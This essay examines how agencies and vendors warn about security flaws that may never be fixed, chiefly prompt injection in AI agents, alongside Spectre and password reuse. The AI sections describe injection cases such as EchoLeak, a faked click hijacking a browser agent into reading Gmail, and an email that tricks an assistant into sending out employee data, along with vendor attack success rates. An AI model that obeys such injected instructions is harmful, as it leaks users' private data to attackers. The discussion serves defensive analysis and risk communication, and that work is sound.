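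Following that instruction would rule out much of what companies want from agents. For example, an assistant that reads a lawyer's email handles sensitive material all day. The introduction uses the word "only" to limit agents to low-risk tasks, but the conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks. CISA's announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, has the softer version. An email bulletin from CISA (2026) and the press release from the NSA (2026) omit the limit to low-risk tasks. In the trade press, Cybersecurity Dive quoted the strict version and TechInformed reported the softer one.

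| Where the advice appears | What it tells organisations |
|---|---|
| Joint guidance, introduction | They "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" |
| Joint guidance, section on deployment | Increase the agent's access and autonomy in phases |
| Joint guidance, conclusion | Deploy incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks" |
| CISA announcement, in HSToday | "Begin with" uses that are low-risk and non-sensitive |
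| Bulletin from CISA | Do not grant broad or unrestricted access |
| Press release from the NSA | Deploy incrementally and keep assessing the risk |
| Cybersecurity Dive | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| TechInformed | Start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding autonomy |

A hospital that follows the introduction would keep AI agents away from patient records until the agencies change their advice, while one that follows the conclusion could start with room bookings and, if that goes well, move on to patient records next year. The second hospital would learn little about prompt injection from success with room bookings, because few attackers would bother with the booking system.

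The agencies may have meant the two statements to fit together, with "only" describing the present and "beginning with" describing the longer term. They write that organisations should expect unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", which suggests that they see the limit as temporary. But other parts of the guidance don't fit a strict limit well. For example, the agencies recommend that several agents and a human approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents had only low-risk tasks. The guidance looks like a compromise among its six authors, although none of them has said so.

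### What the agencies did not say

The agencies mention prompt injection by name in only five places in a document of nearly thirty pages. They list it among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, and give the example of a phishing email that causes an agent to download malware. They do not call it permanent, and they do not rank the threats by how hard they are to fix. Their most pessimistic remark is that the limits of current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

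CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that the guidance flags prompt injection, then adds that some companies admit the problem "may never be solved". The statement about companies is accurate, but the reporter added it as background. Readers, or anyone summarising the article, could easily attribute that view to all six agencies. CyberScoop also reports a warning that "most organizations" give agents far more access than they can safely monitor. The agencies themselves say, more mildly, that organisations "often" grant permissions too broadly during design.

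The joint guidance by six agencies does not state that prompt injection is permanent. Such a statement would carry more weight than the signed blog post by David C, the NCSC's technical director. The NCSC co-wrote the guidance five months after publishing his post, but left out his central argument. Organisations that read only the joint guidance would learn that they should be cautious for now, but not that the cause might never go away.

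The advice on filters also differs. The agencies recommend that developers "integrate prompt injection filters and semantic analysis to detect malicious instructions". David C accepted that products can reduce the risk and objected to claims that they can stop it, so this advice does not strictly contradict him. The agencies also write that input controls can only "partially mitigate" common risks. But they do not explain, as the BSI did in 2023, why a filter is likely to miss a reworded attack. OpenAI had written in March that such systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie.

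The recommendation lost more of its meaning when Reed Smith, a law firm, advised clients to place filters "between the user and the AI". A filter there checks what the user types, but it would miss indirect prompt injection attacks such as EchoLeak, which place instructions in an email or web page that the agent opens by itself.

### OWASP turns from prevention to containment

OWASP's statements in 2026 are closer to the NCSC post than to the joint guidance. On 11 June it published version 2.01 of a report on AI agent security. According to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026), the report describes prompt injection as a structural weakness in these systems that a future release may not fix. OWASP links it to six of the ten categories in its list of main agent risks.

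The evidence that prompt injection causes most of the harm is less clear. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) opens with the case of LiteLLM, a software library used in many agents. Nearly 47,000 people or systems downloaded a version with a backdoor during the three hours it was available in March. An AI agent carried out the attack, but that does not make it a prompt injection. Tech Times traces the campaign to a misconfigured build system at a security vendor, an ordinary mistake that the vendor could correct.

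OWASP also put prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language model applications. Such rankings reflect what experts fear as well as what has happened, a difficulty suggested by the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Weighing those fears may be reasonable for a new technology, but an organisation with a limited budget would want to know how much of the ranking rests on recorded attacks.

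The more significant change was in the advice. *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, a post by the software security company Mend, reports that the project's leaders tell developers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled, and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Researchers had already taken this approach when designing agents.

Managers can apply this approach through two rules of thumb. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. A single injection can make any agent with all three abilities leak data. Meta turned this into a "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the three unless a person approves its actions. Tech Times observes that nobody limits an agent's abilities for a problem they expect to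 patch. That is a fair inference, although a company might also adopt the rule as a stopgap while it waits for better models.

Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, thinks the rules help limit damage but are not complete defences. He told Poireault that researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two of the three abilities, and that other standard protections had also failed. In some attacks, lists of approved commands had helped the attacker because the commands the agent needed were already on the list. In others, the agent's own output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

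### One exploit and the whole class

Vendors can patch a single prompt injection attack while accepting that the underlying weakness will remain. To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get instructions to the model, a model that follows them, and a way to send the data out. OpenAI calls the first a "source" and the last a "sink". Vendors cannot reliably stop a model from following injected instructions, but they can block a particular sink with ordinary software. The CVE for EchoLeak covered one attack of this kind in one product.

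The growing number of CVEs does not show whether the models themselves have become easier or harder to fool. Help Net Security notes that OWASP's 2025 report described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists actual CVEs, vendor advisories and breaches. This change shows that researchers and criminals are finding more routes of attack and that vendors are closing some of them.

A vendor may also fix a flaw without a CVE. OpenAI's December update consisted of a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, and the company mentioned no CVE in its post. Users had nothing to install and no version number to check, so a CVE would have had limited use for them. But without one, outsiders have no public record of what the attack was or whether it works again after the next round of training.

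A single news story can mix ordinary bugs with the permanent weakness. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) argued that four attacks on AI agents, published by researchers within about ten days in July, shared one flaw. In one of them, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could hijack Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether the click was real. Six lines of code could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. Manifold rated the vulnerability high in severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

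A developer can add the missing check on the click without making the model better at resisting injections. The attacks are similar in that a trusted agent makes any mistake more damaging. But describing them as one flaw could lead a vendor's customers to think that a fixable bug is permanent, or that fixing the bug also removed a permanent weakness.

Whether a vendor should treat a report as a vulnerability depends largely on what the researcher has found. Under the CVE rules, a vendor has good grounds for declining to assign a CVE number to a new phrase that only gets past a filter. Those grounds are much weaker if the phrase also sends private data through a route the vendor could close. A report that language models confuse data with instructions identifies no particular product defect to which the vendor could assign a number. AMD made a similar distinction when it decided that its old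 guidance covered some new Spectre techniques.

Vendors can pay for a finding without calling it a vulnerability in the usual sense. OpenAI rewards researchers who identify "new prompt-injection paths or potential data-exposure risks". This gives researchers a reason to report attacks that would never receive a CVE, but it also lets the company decide how much the public learns about them.

### What the published success rates measure

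Some vendors now publish how often attacks succeed, which is more useful to customers than a warning that the problem will last. But the figures depend heavily on the test. In its March post, OpenAI described an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The attacker sent an email that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring and claimed in it that the recipient's assistant had "full authorization" to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system.

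In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. The user was asking for the kind of material the attacker had planted, so the success rate might be much lower with other requests. But people do give agents broad requests like this one, and an attacker who knows the victim's job could guess what the victim is likely to ask.

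According to OpenAI's newest figures, from October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect ones. The indirect rate is nearly 300 times as high, and it is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' emails. A company that quoted only the direct rate would badly mislead customers about that risk.

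These percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, some of which measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The Decoder's article on OpenAI doesn't mention the multiple attempts when it reports that Claude Opus 4.5 falls for targeted attacks "more than three times out of ten", which it calls an unacceptable failure rate. The figure appears to be Gray Swan's 33.6% for up to ten attempts, rather than its 4.7% for one.

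Both figures are correct, and which one a customer needs depends on how often an attacker can try. The customer also needs to know whether the attackers in each test could adapt to the defences, what tools the agent had, and whether the vendor's other safeguards were switched on. Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, for example, is weak evidence of how well an agent that works mainly with email would resist attack.

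## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to warnings

Psychologists have studied for decades when people act on warnings, mostly using messages about health, and other researchers have run similar experiments on computer security. Warnings generally work better when they recommend an action that readers believe will help. Researchers have learned much less about how people respond when told that a danger is permanent.

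### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. The extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte proposed in 1992, is one of the main theories of how such messages work. In this model, readers first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat doesn't worry them. Otherwise, they judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both try to deal with the danger. People who doubt either one try to deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

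The advice that agencies and vendors have given about the three unfixable flaws varies a good deal on both counts.

| Advice | Does it work? | Can the reader do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the processor (CERT/CC, first version) | Yes, if an unaffected processor exists | Almost nobody could |
| Install updates (CERT/CC, later version) | Partly | Usually |
| Use a different password for every account | Yes, against credential stuffing | Not from memory |
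| Keep language models out of systems that are too sensitive (David C) | Yes | Yes, if nobody has built the system yet |
| Check each of the agent's confirmation requests (OpenAI) | Partly | For a while, until the requests become routine |

By this standard, CERT/CC's first note was a poor warning even though it was accurate. But the theory concerns what readers believe, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks an update removes Spectre will install it more willingly than someone who knows it does not.

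### Do warnings without a remedy backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these ideas. It combined 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total, and compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. It measured the difference as d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Overall, d was 0.29 for a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which is a modest effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who did not.

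Messages that assured readers that the recommended action worked, or that they could do it, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages with neither assurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a strong version of the theory, in which a fear appeal without an assurance backfires, and a weak version, in which it merely works less well. The results supported the weak version, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse.

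They also found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, as for things they have to keep doing (0.43 against 0.21). That is discouraging for warnings about unfixable flaws, which people have to keep managing, for example by choosing a new password for every new account or reviewing an AI agent's permissions each time its job changes. Setting up a passkey is more like a one-time action, although people have to do it for each account.

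Making a warning more frightening probably doesn't help much. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in effect between moderately and highly frightening messages in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison.

In an earlier analysis, *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more pessimistic about warnings that offer no workable remedy. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, and six met these criteria. In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the messages also raise efficacy.

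Peters and colleagues made a cleaner comparison but had only six studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they mostly compared messages with and without an assurance across different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. They also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Both analyses support including a workable action in a warning, but they don't establish whether a warning without one has a small effect or none.

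### Saying nothing about a remedy, and saying that it is imperfect

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. They distinguished messages that omit any assurance that the recommended action works from messages that say it may fail. Most earlier researchers had treated the two as the same. An agency that admits a flaw is unfixable is sending the second kind of message, at least about patches.

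One message they classified as negative read, "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV". A positive message from the same experiment said that using a condom could prevent infection. The negative message describes a residual risk and is structured much like a warning to a company that an injection may still get past its defences.

| What the message said about the action | Comparisons | Effect of the fear appeal (d) |
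|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 17 | 0.23 |

Messages clearly helped when they told people that the action works. Messages that cast doubt on whether it works did no detectable harm compared with saying nothing, and people who saw them still followed the advice more than the comparison groups did. This is mildly reassuring for an agency that wants to be candid, but only 1,311 people saw the messages that cast doubt. Once Bigsby and Albarracín allowed for the other differences between studies, the plausible results ranged from a moderate harm to a fairly large benefit.

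Telling readers that they were able to carry out the action made no difference by itself. This is surprising, because the theory gives both beliefs equal importance. Perhaps most of the recommended actions were so easy that nobody needed encouragement. Replacing every processor in a company is hard, so this result doesn't show that feasibility is unimportant.

Bigsby and Albarracín found no experiment that tested the message most relevant to unfixable flaws, that an action is easy to take but won't remove the problem. An honest advisory about Spectre or prompt injection has to include that message. About 80% of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín studied also concerned health, where people may be more used to imperfect protection than they are with computers.

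### Fear appeals in computer security

Johnston and Warkentin (2010), in *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*, applied this approach to spyware, software that secretly collects information from a computer. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements, some of which established whether a person kept important data on a particular computer and was responsible for removing spyware from it. This was a sensible check, because a warning can only change the behaviour of someone whose job it is to respond. But spyware is an easier subject than the flaws discussed here, since a user can install a program that removes it.

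Boss, Galletta and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Users Have to Fear?*, studied how to persuade people to back up their files, which is a closer parallel to unfixable risks. Nobody can guarantee that a disk will never fail. Backups reduce the harm from a failure but don't prevent it, and people have to keep making them. Boss and colleagues also compared what people intended to do with what they did, which many researchers in this field don't do.

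The wording and appearance of a warning seem to have small effects. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with roughly 1,500 participants in which a prominent, highly threatening warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to act than an inconspicuous, mild one. However, the version people saw accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their intentions. On average, the mild warning did slightly worse than no fear appeal, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Because the two warnings differed in prominence and threat, this comparison can't separate the effect of a larger font from that of a scarier message.

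Lowry, Moody and colleagues, in *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management*, describe a fragmented field in which researchers have extended the same few theories in different ways and reached conflicting conclusions. An agency should therefore be wary of relying on any single experiment.

### What people understood from password warnings

*What was that site doing with my Facebook password?* (Golla, Wei and colleagues, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on any of the three flaws. Some companies search stolen password lists for their customers' details and write to anyone whose password matches. The title is based on a customer's puzzled reaction to one of these messages.

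Golla and colleagues collected 24 real notifications that companies had sent in situations that password reuse might have caused. They chose six, from Facebook, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn and Netflix, and rewrote them as if they came from an invented company, AcmeCo. They then showed one of the six to each of 180 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

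Two-thirds of respondents said the notifications would make them moderately or extremely concerned, and 96% considered it at least a medium priority to act. Most thought somebody had hacked their account or tried to log in. Only 21% mentioned a breach at another company as a possible cause, and 19% mentioned password reuse. When Golla and colleagues asked for three actions people might take, just 29% mentioned changing their password.

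The researchers then wrote a better notification. It said that another company had probably been breached, and that the customer's AcmeCo account might be affected because many people reuse passwords. It required a new AcmeCo password, told customers to change similar passwords elsewhere, and recommended a second factor and a password manager. The researchers tested this notification and 14 variants on 588 new participants, each randomly assigned to one version.

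Only 45% of people who saw the full explanation selected password reuse, its main point, as a possible cause. The share fell to 10% when the message referred vaguely to a "potential security incident".

Across all versions, 90% said they would change their AcmeCo password, but most versions told them they had to. Of those who intended to change it, 59% planned to alter a few characters of the old password and 11% planned to use one they already had on another site. These plans would leave about 70% of this group exposed to the same attack, since attackers routinely try small variations on stolen passwords.

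Their plans for other accounts were no better:

| Which other passwords people would change | Share |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2% |
| Those similar to the compromised one | 19.7% |
| Those identical to it | 15.6% |
| All of them | 15.3% |
| Those for important accounts | 14.1% |

Many of those who would change none saw no connection between AcmeCo and their other accounts. One wrote, "Unless I heard from a company that was hacked, I'm not concerned."

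The threat and efficacy model does not explain this pattern well. These people took the threat seriously and believed they could do something about it, so the warning worked by the model's standards, and an agency that measured only whether people felt alarmed and took action would have counted it as a success. But they were mistaken about which action would help. Although 84% agreed that a unique password for each account would improve their security, half also thought it would help to change all their similar passwords to one new one.

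Some of these choices may also have been reasonable for people who rely on memory. But after seeing the notification, only 37% said they were likely to use a password manager, while 64% said they were likely to use a second factor. Recommending these tools in the message did not significantly change either figure. Golla and colleagues concluded that notifications alone cannot solve password reuse, and suggested that browsers and password managers do more to prevent it.

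The timing of a warning may also matter. Golla and colleagues describe an experiment by Jenkins and others in which warnings significantly reduced reuse when they appeared as people were choosing a password. Someone choosing a password has one decision to make, while someone who hears about a breach months later may have dozens of passwords to change.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may worry that admitting what they don't know will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website.

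In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers then asked how much people trusted the number and the people who produced it.

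Combining the four online experiments gave these effects, compared with showing the figure alone:

| Measure | With a numerical range (d) | With a statement in words (d) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced people's trust in the number and barely affected their trust in its source, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced both more. The topic made little difference. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less from the start, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

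The BBC experiment had 1,531 participants, who read a real article on unemployment. Adding a range to the headline figure, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", made it seem slightly less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. This is good evidence that ranges are safe to publish, but weaker evidence that verbal caveats are, because the only purely verbal version on the BBC site added "an estimated", which readers in the earlier experiments had hardly noticed. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

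Vendors should therefore publish attack success rates with a range instead of writing that "some risk remains". A customer who reads that between 1% and 4% of attacks succeeded can plan for that, and probably won't think less of the company for disclosing it.

### A permanent flaw is a different kind of news

We can learn little from these results about how people respond when told that a flaw cannot be fixed. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about facts such as an unemployment figure, which has a true value that statisticians are unsure of only because they have not counted everyone. They deliberately excluded uncertainty about the future. David C's statement that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated is a prediction about future research. CERT/CC gave its bad news about Spectre without any uncertainty, writing that only new hardware would fully remove it.

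Research on vaccines is a closer comparison, because health authorities also have to decide whether to reveal known drawbacks. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Openness about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines increased trust but made people less willing to accept the vaccines.

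If the same is true of software, the effects of being candid about flaws would depend on who is speaking. A vendor that admitted its AI agent had a permanent weakness might earn trust but lose sales. Lower acceptance would suit a security agency that wants companies to keep AI agents away from sensitive data, but not one that wants people to install an imperfect update, because some might decide the update wasn't worth the trouble.

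Disclosing uncertainty early can also help preserve confidence if bad news follows. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues told some of their 2,165 survey participants about the range of uncertainty around a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness. This did not make people less willing to take it. When the researchers later revealed that the results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had received the warning kept more of their confidence. By this reasoning, a company that says in advance that new attacks will keep appearing should lose less public confidence when one does than a company that calls its product "immune", as Intel did in January 2018.

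The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports on a study of how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its statements about vaccines in 2025. The study found that even subtle changes in wording affected how people saw both the vaccines and the authorities. The effect may be smaller for security advice, because processors are not politically contested in the way vaccines are.

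In a security study by Golla and colleagues, 45% of participants said they would trust AcmeCo more after reading a notification, and 36% said their trust would not change. Trust was lower in one version where AcmeCo itself had suffered the breach. People seem to give a company more credit for warning them about somebody else's failure than for admitting its own, which is what a vendor does when it announces a permanent flaw in its product.

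### Intentions, and the people who took part

Most of these researchers measured what people said they would do. Golla and colleagues treat such answers as an upper limit on real behaviour, and cite a study in which fewer than half of participants changed their LinkedIn password after the company notified them of a breach. The answers are more useful for comparing messages. If one version makes twice as many people recognise password reuse as the cause, it is probably better, even if both figures are too high.

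The participants also differ from the people who decide whether a company buys an AI agent. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Golla and colleagues recruited members of the public, who imagined having an account with AcmeCo. A company's decision may involve a security team, a lawyer, a budget holder and a manager who has already promised the product to staff, so one of them could believe a warning and still be overruled.

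Technical knowledge may also change how people respond to a warning, sometimes for the worse. About a quarter of the participants in the second password study had worked or studied in a technical field. They were more likely than the others to say they would use a password manager, but also more likely to keep their password and less likely to believe the notification was official. Golla and colleagues suspect overconfidence. A security professional might similarly read that prompt injection is permanent and conclude the warning is meant for less careful companies.

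### An experiment on the promise of a fix

None of the experiments described above varied only whether a message said that a fix would come. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Participants who choose software for their employers could read one of three versions of an advisory about an AI agent that handles company email. All three would describe the same flaw, attacks and success rate, and only one sentence would differ. The first version would say that the vendor expects to release a fix within six months, the second would say that the vendor does not expect there ever to be a fix, and the third would leave the sentence out. Half of each group would also receive a practical recommendation, such as requiring a person to approve every outgoing message.

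Participants would then use a realistic settings page to choose whether the agent could read private files or send email unsupervised. This requires more commitment than ticking "likely", though it is still not a real deployment. The researchers should also ask how serious the flaw seemed, because participants may take "no fix" to mean that the flaw is more serious. A month later, the researchers could announce an update that blocks one attack but leaves the weakness in place, and see who relaxes the permissions.

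Telling people that a risk will never be fixed could plausibly make them either less or more likely to act. Under the threat and efficacy model, people who hear this and receive no other advice may give up and leave the agent as it is. But promising a fix could also encourage inaction, because it gives a busy manager a reason to accept the risk for six months and wait. In that case, saying there will never be a fix would lead to tighter permissions.

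The main obstacle is finding enough participants. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual level of significance requires roughly 16/d² people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, close to the difference Tannenbaum and colleagues found between messages with and without an assurance, each group would need about 400 people. Six groups would require about 2,400 software buyers, who are much harder to recruit than students or Mechanical Turk workers.

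## What organisations and users did after the warnings

The largest recorded changes in behaviour came when a company altered a product for all its users at once. Most people did not act when they had to do so individually. Records of behaviour are better evidence than what people say they intend to do in most surveys, but something else usually changed at the same time as the warning, so it is often unclear how much the warning contributed.

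### Chrome gives each website its own process

Browser makers first responded to Spectre by making clocks less precise and adding protective code to compiled JavaScript. Chrome had often run several websites in one process, so code in an advert from another site could use Spectre to read a news site's private data. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google then gave each site its own process and kept most sensitive files from other sites out of it. The advert's code can still exploit the processor, but the memory it can read contains much less sensitive data.

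Google turned on Site Isolation by default for every site in Chrome 67 on Windows, Mac, Linux and Chrome OS, according to Chromium's developer page *Site Isolation*. The change came in mid-2018 and required nothing from users. Phones, which have less memory, received less protection. In 2019, Google announced in the Chromium Blog post *Recent Site Isolation improvements* that Chrome for Android now isolated sites where users enter passwords.

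The main drawback of Site Isolation is that it uses more memory. For two weeks in October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared equal-sized groups of Windows users with and without it. With Site Isolation, the median user's browser ran 6.2 processes for web pages instead of 4.4, and used 685 MB of memory instead of 610 MB. Memory use was 9% to 13% higher across the range from light to heavy users. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing, although the back and forward buttons slowed down more. These are good estimates because Google measured both groups over the same period.

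The Spectre announcement's contribution is harder to judge. Google had begun the project years earlier to contain ordinary browser bugs, and it took five years, about 350 contributors and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code. Google had already built much of the remedy by January 2018. Spectre made the project more urgent, but a company starting from nothing that month could not have finished it by the summer.

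Expecting the flaw to last seems to have affected the choice of remedy. Reis and colleagues thought chip makers were unlikely to give up speculative execution. Browser makers could not simply fix a bug, so the team argued for changing the browser's architecture. When Site Isolation is on, Chrome restores precise clocks and removes the compiler's protective code, which had slowed some programs by up to 15%. Google had already concluded that coarser clocks and protective code could not stop every attack.

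Reports of bugs that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after. Most of these bugs were the ordinary kind that Google had originally set out to contain. Nobody can make the same comparison for Spectre attacks, because they leave no traces to count.

### What mitigations cost on newer processors

Mitigations slowed the computers of companies that kept them on, and the size of the slowdown depended on the age of the processor and the kind of work. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, ran the same test programs on several generations of processors with different mitigations switched on and off.

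With mitigations, a test that made frequent requests to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took more than 30% longer on older processors and less than 3% longer on the newest. A test of JavaScript in the Firefox browser slowed by about 20% on both old and new processors. Heavy calculations within a single process hardly slowed at all.

Chip makers had fixed several of the flaws related to Spectre, including Meltdown, in newer hardware. Behrens found that the kernel test improved mainly because newer chips did not need some mitigations that had slowed older chips considerably. The JavaScript test did not improve, because its mitigations were for attacks that still worked on the newest chips. Someone who had followed CERT/CC's withdrawn advice and replaced the processor a few years later would therefore have regained most of the lost speed on some kinds of work, but would still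 have been vulnerable to Spectre.

Owners of older machines could in principle recover some speed without new hardware. Behrens helped to build WARD, an experimental operating system that eliminates up to half of the slowdown from mitigations on processors from before 2018. Like Site Isolation, WARD is designed on the assumption that the processor will leak, so it moves secrets elsewhere. When a program makes a routine request to the kernel, WARD keeps other programs' data out of the memory that the processor can reach at that moment, which lets it skip some of the slower mitigations.

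### Switching protections off for speed

In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, decided after discussions with Intel to drop some Spectre mitigations from Intel's graphics compute software, which lets programs use graphics chips for general calculations. Removing them could make the software up to 20% faster. The companies' security teams agreed that the kernel already dealt with Spectre and that the extra mitigations no longer gave enough protection to justify the slowdown.

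Chrome's engineers had reasoned similarly when they removed the protective code from the JavaScript compiler. In both cases, developers removed one mitigation because they trusted another, not because they had decided the flaw no longer mattered. This leaves less margin for error, since anyone who runs Ubuntu's graphics software on a modified kernel without the Spectre protections has neither protection.

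A permanent flaw makes decisions to switch off mitigations likely, because a mitigation slows the machine every day, while its benefit is invisible if no attack comes. Each year without a known attack may strengthen the case for switching it off, even though the mitigation could be part of the reason no attacks are known.

### Warnings at the moment of login

In February 2019 Google released Password Checkup, a Chrome extension that compared the username and password at each login with a list of about 4 billion leaked ones. If it found a match, it displayed a warning that named the site and told the user to change the password. It worked on any site whose login page it could recognise, including small sites that had no warning system of their own.

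During the first four weeks, 667,716 people installed the extension. It checked 21 million logins and found leaked credentials in 316,531, or 1.5%. Users changed the password after 26% of the warnings and told the extension to ignore another 26%. They apparently did neither for the remaining half or so during the measurement period.

These people had chosen to install a security tool, so the general public would probably have responded less often. However, some of them may have changed their passwords after the four weeks ended. Leaked credentials appeared in 6.3% of logins to entertainment sites but only 0.3% of logins to financial ones. The difference is consistent with people reusing passwords where they have little to lose, as Florencio and colleagues recommended, but banks may also have already forced customers to replace leaked passwords.

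The new passwords had an average strength of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, up from 1.6 for the old ones, and 94% scored at least as high as the passwords they replaced. But Google could not tell from its anonymous data whether people were also using the new passwords on other sites.

### Password changes after a breach

*(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used records from 249 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. The monitoring software stored scrambled versions of every password typed into a website in 2017 and 2018, along with scrambled fragments that showed when two passwords were similar. The researchers could therefore see whether people reused their new passwords.

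Nine sites used by the participants announced breaches in that period, and 63 participants had an account on at least one of them. Only 21 of the 63 (33%) changed their password on the breached site after the announcement, and eight (13%) did so within three months. Eighteen of the 21 changed a Yahoo password. The other 31 Yahoo users in the study kept theirs, although Yahoo had announced that the breach affected every account.

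The 21 participants who changed a password had an average of 30 other accounts with similar passwords. Within a month, 14 of them had changed at least one of these, but on average they changed only four. The new passwords were also more similar to the participants' other passwords than the old ones had been, so changing a password sometimes increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

The sample is small, and 57% of the whole group were students. The records don't show who saw a warning. Some participants may never have heard about the breach, and others may have changed their password months later because they had forgotten it. The 33% therefore probably includes some people who were not responding to the breach, which makes the 13% a better guide to the effect of the news. The 13% is still far below the 90% of participants who told Golla and colleagues that they would change their password,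 although most of those participants had read a message requiring them to change it.

Password Checkup's 26% isn't directly comparable with the 13%, because Google counted warnings, some of which may have gone to the same person, while Bhagavatula and colleagues counted people. Still, a warning during login has clear advantages, since it reaches someone who is using the account and identifies a password that a thief already has.

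### Services that decided for everyone

In 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification for its users. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and required over 2 million YouTube creators to use it. By contrast, fewer than 3.1% of people who had had an account hijacked turned on a second factor after recovering it.

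Kim reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users", which seems to compare the same accounts before and after enrolment. SC Media's *Google mandatory two-step verification cut compromises in half* instead describes enrolled accounts as half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. A general decline in attacks could distort the first comparison, and the second could be wrong if Google had enrolled people who were already safer. Google also counted the compromises itself and did not explain how it detected them. Compromises very plausibly did fall, because a second factor blocks attacks that rely on a password alone, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

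GitHub, where programmers store and share code, announced in May 2022 that people who contribute code would have to use two-factor authentication by the end of 2023. According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. Its use among all active contributors rose by 54%, although many had not yet received the requirement.

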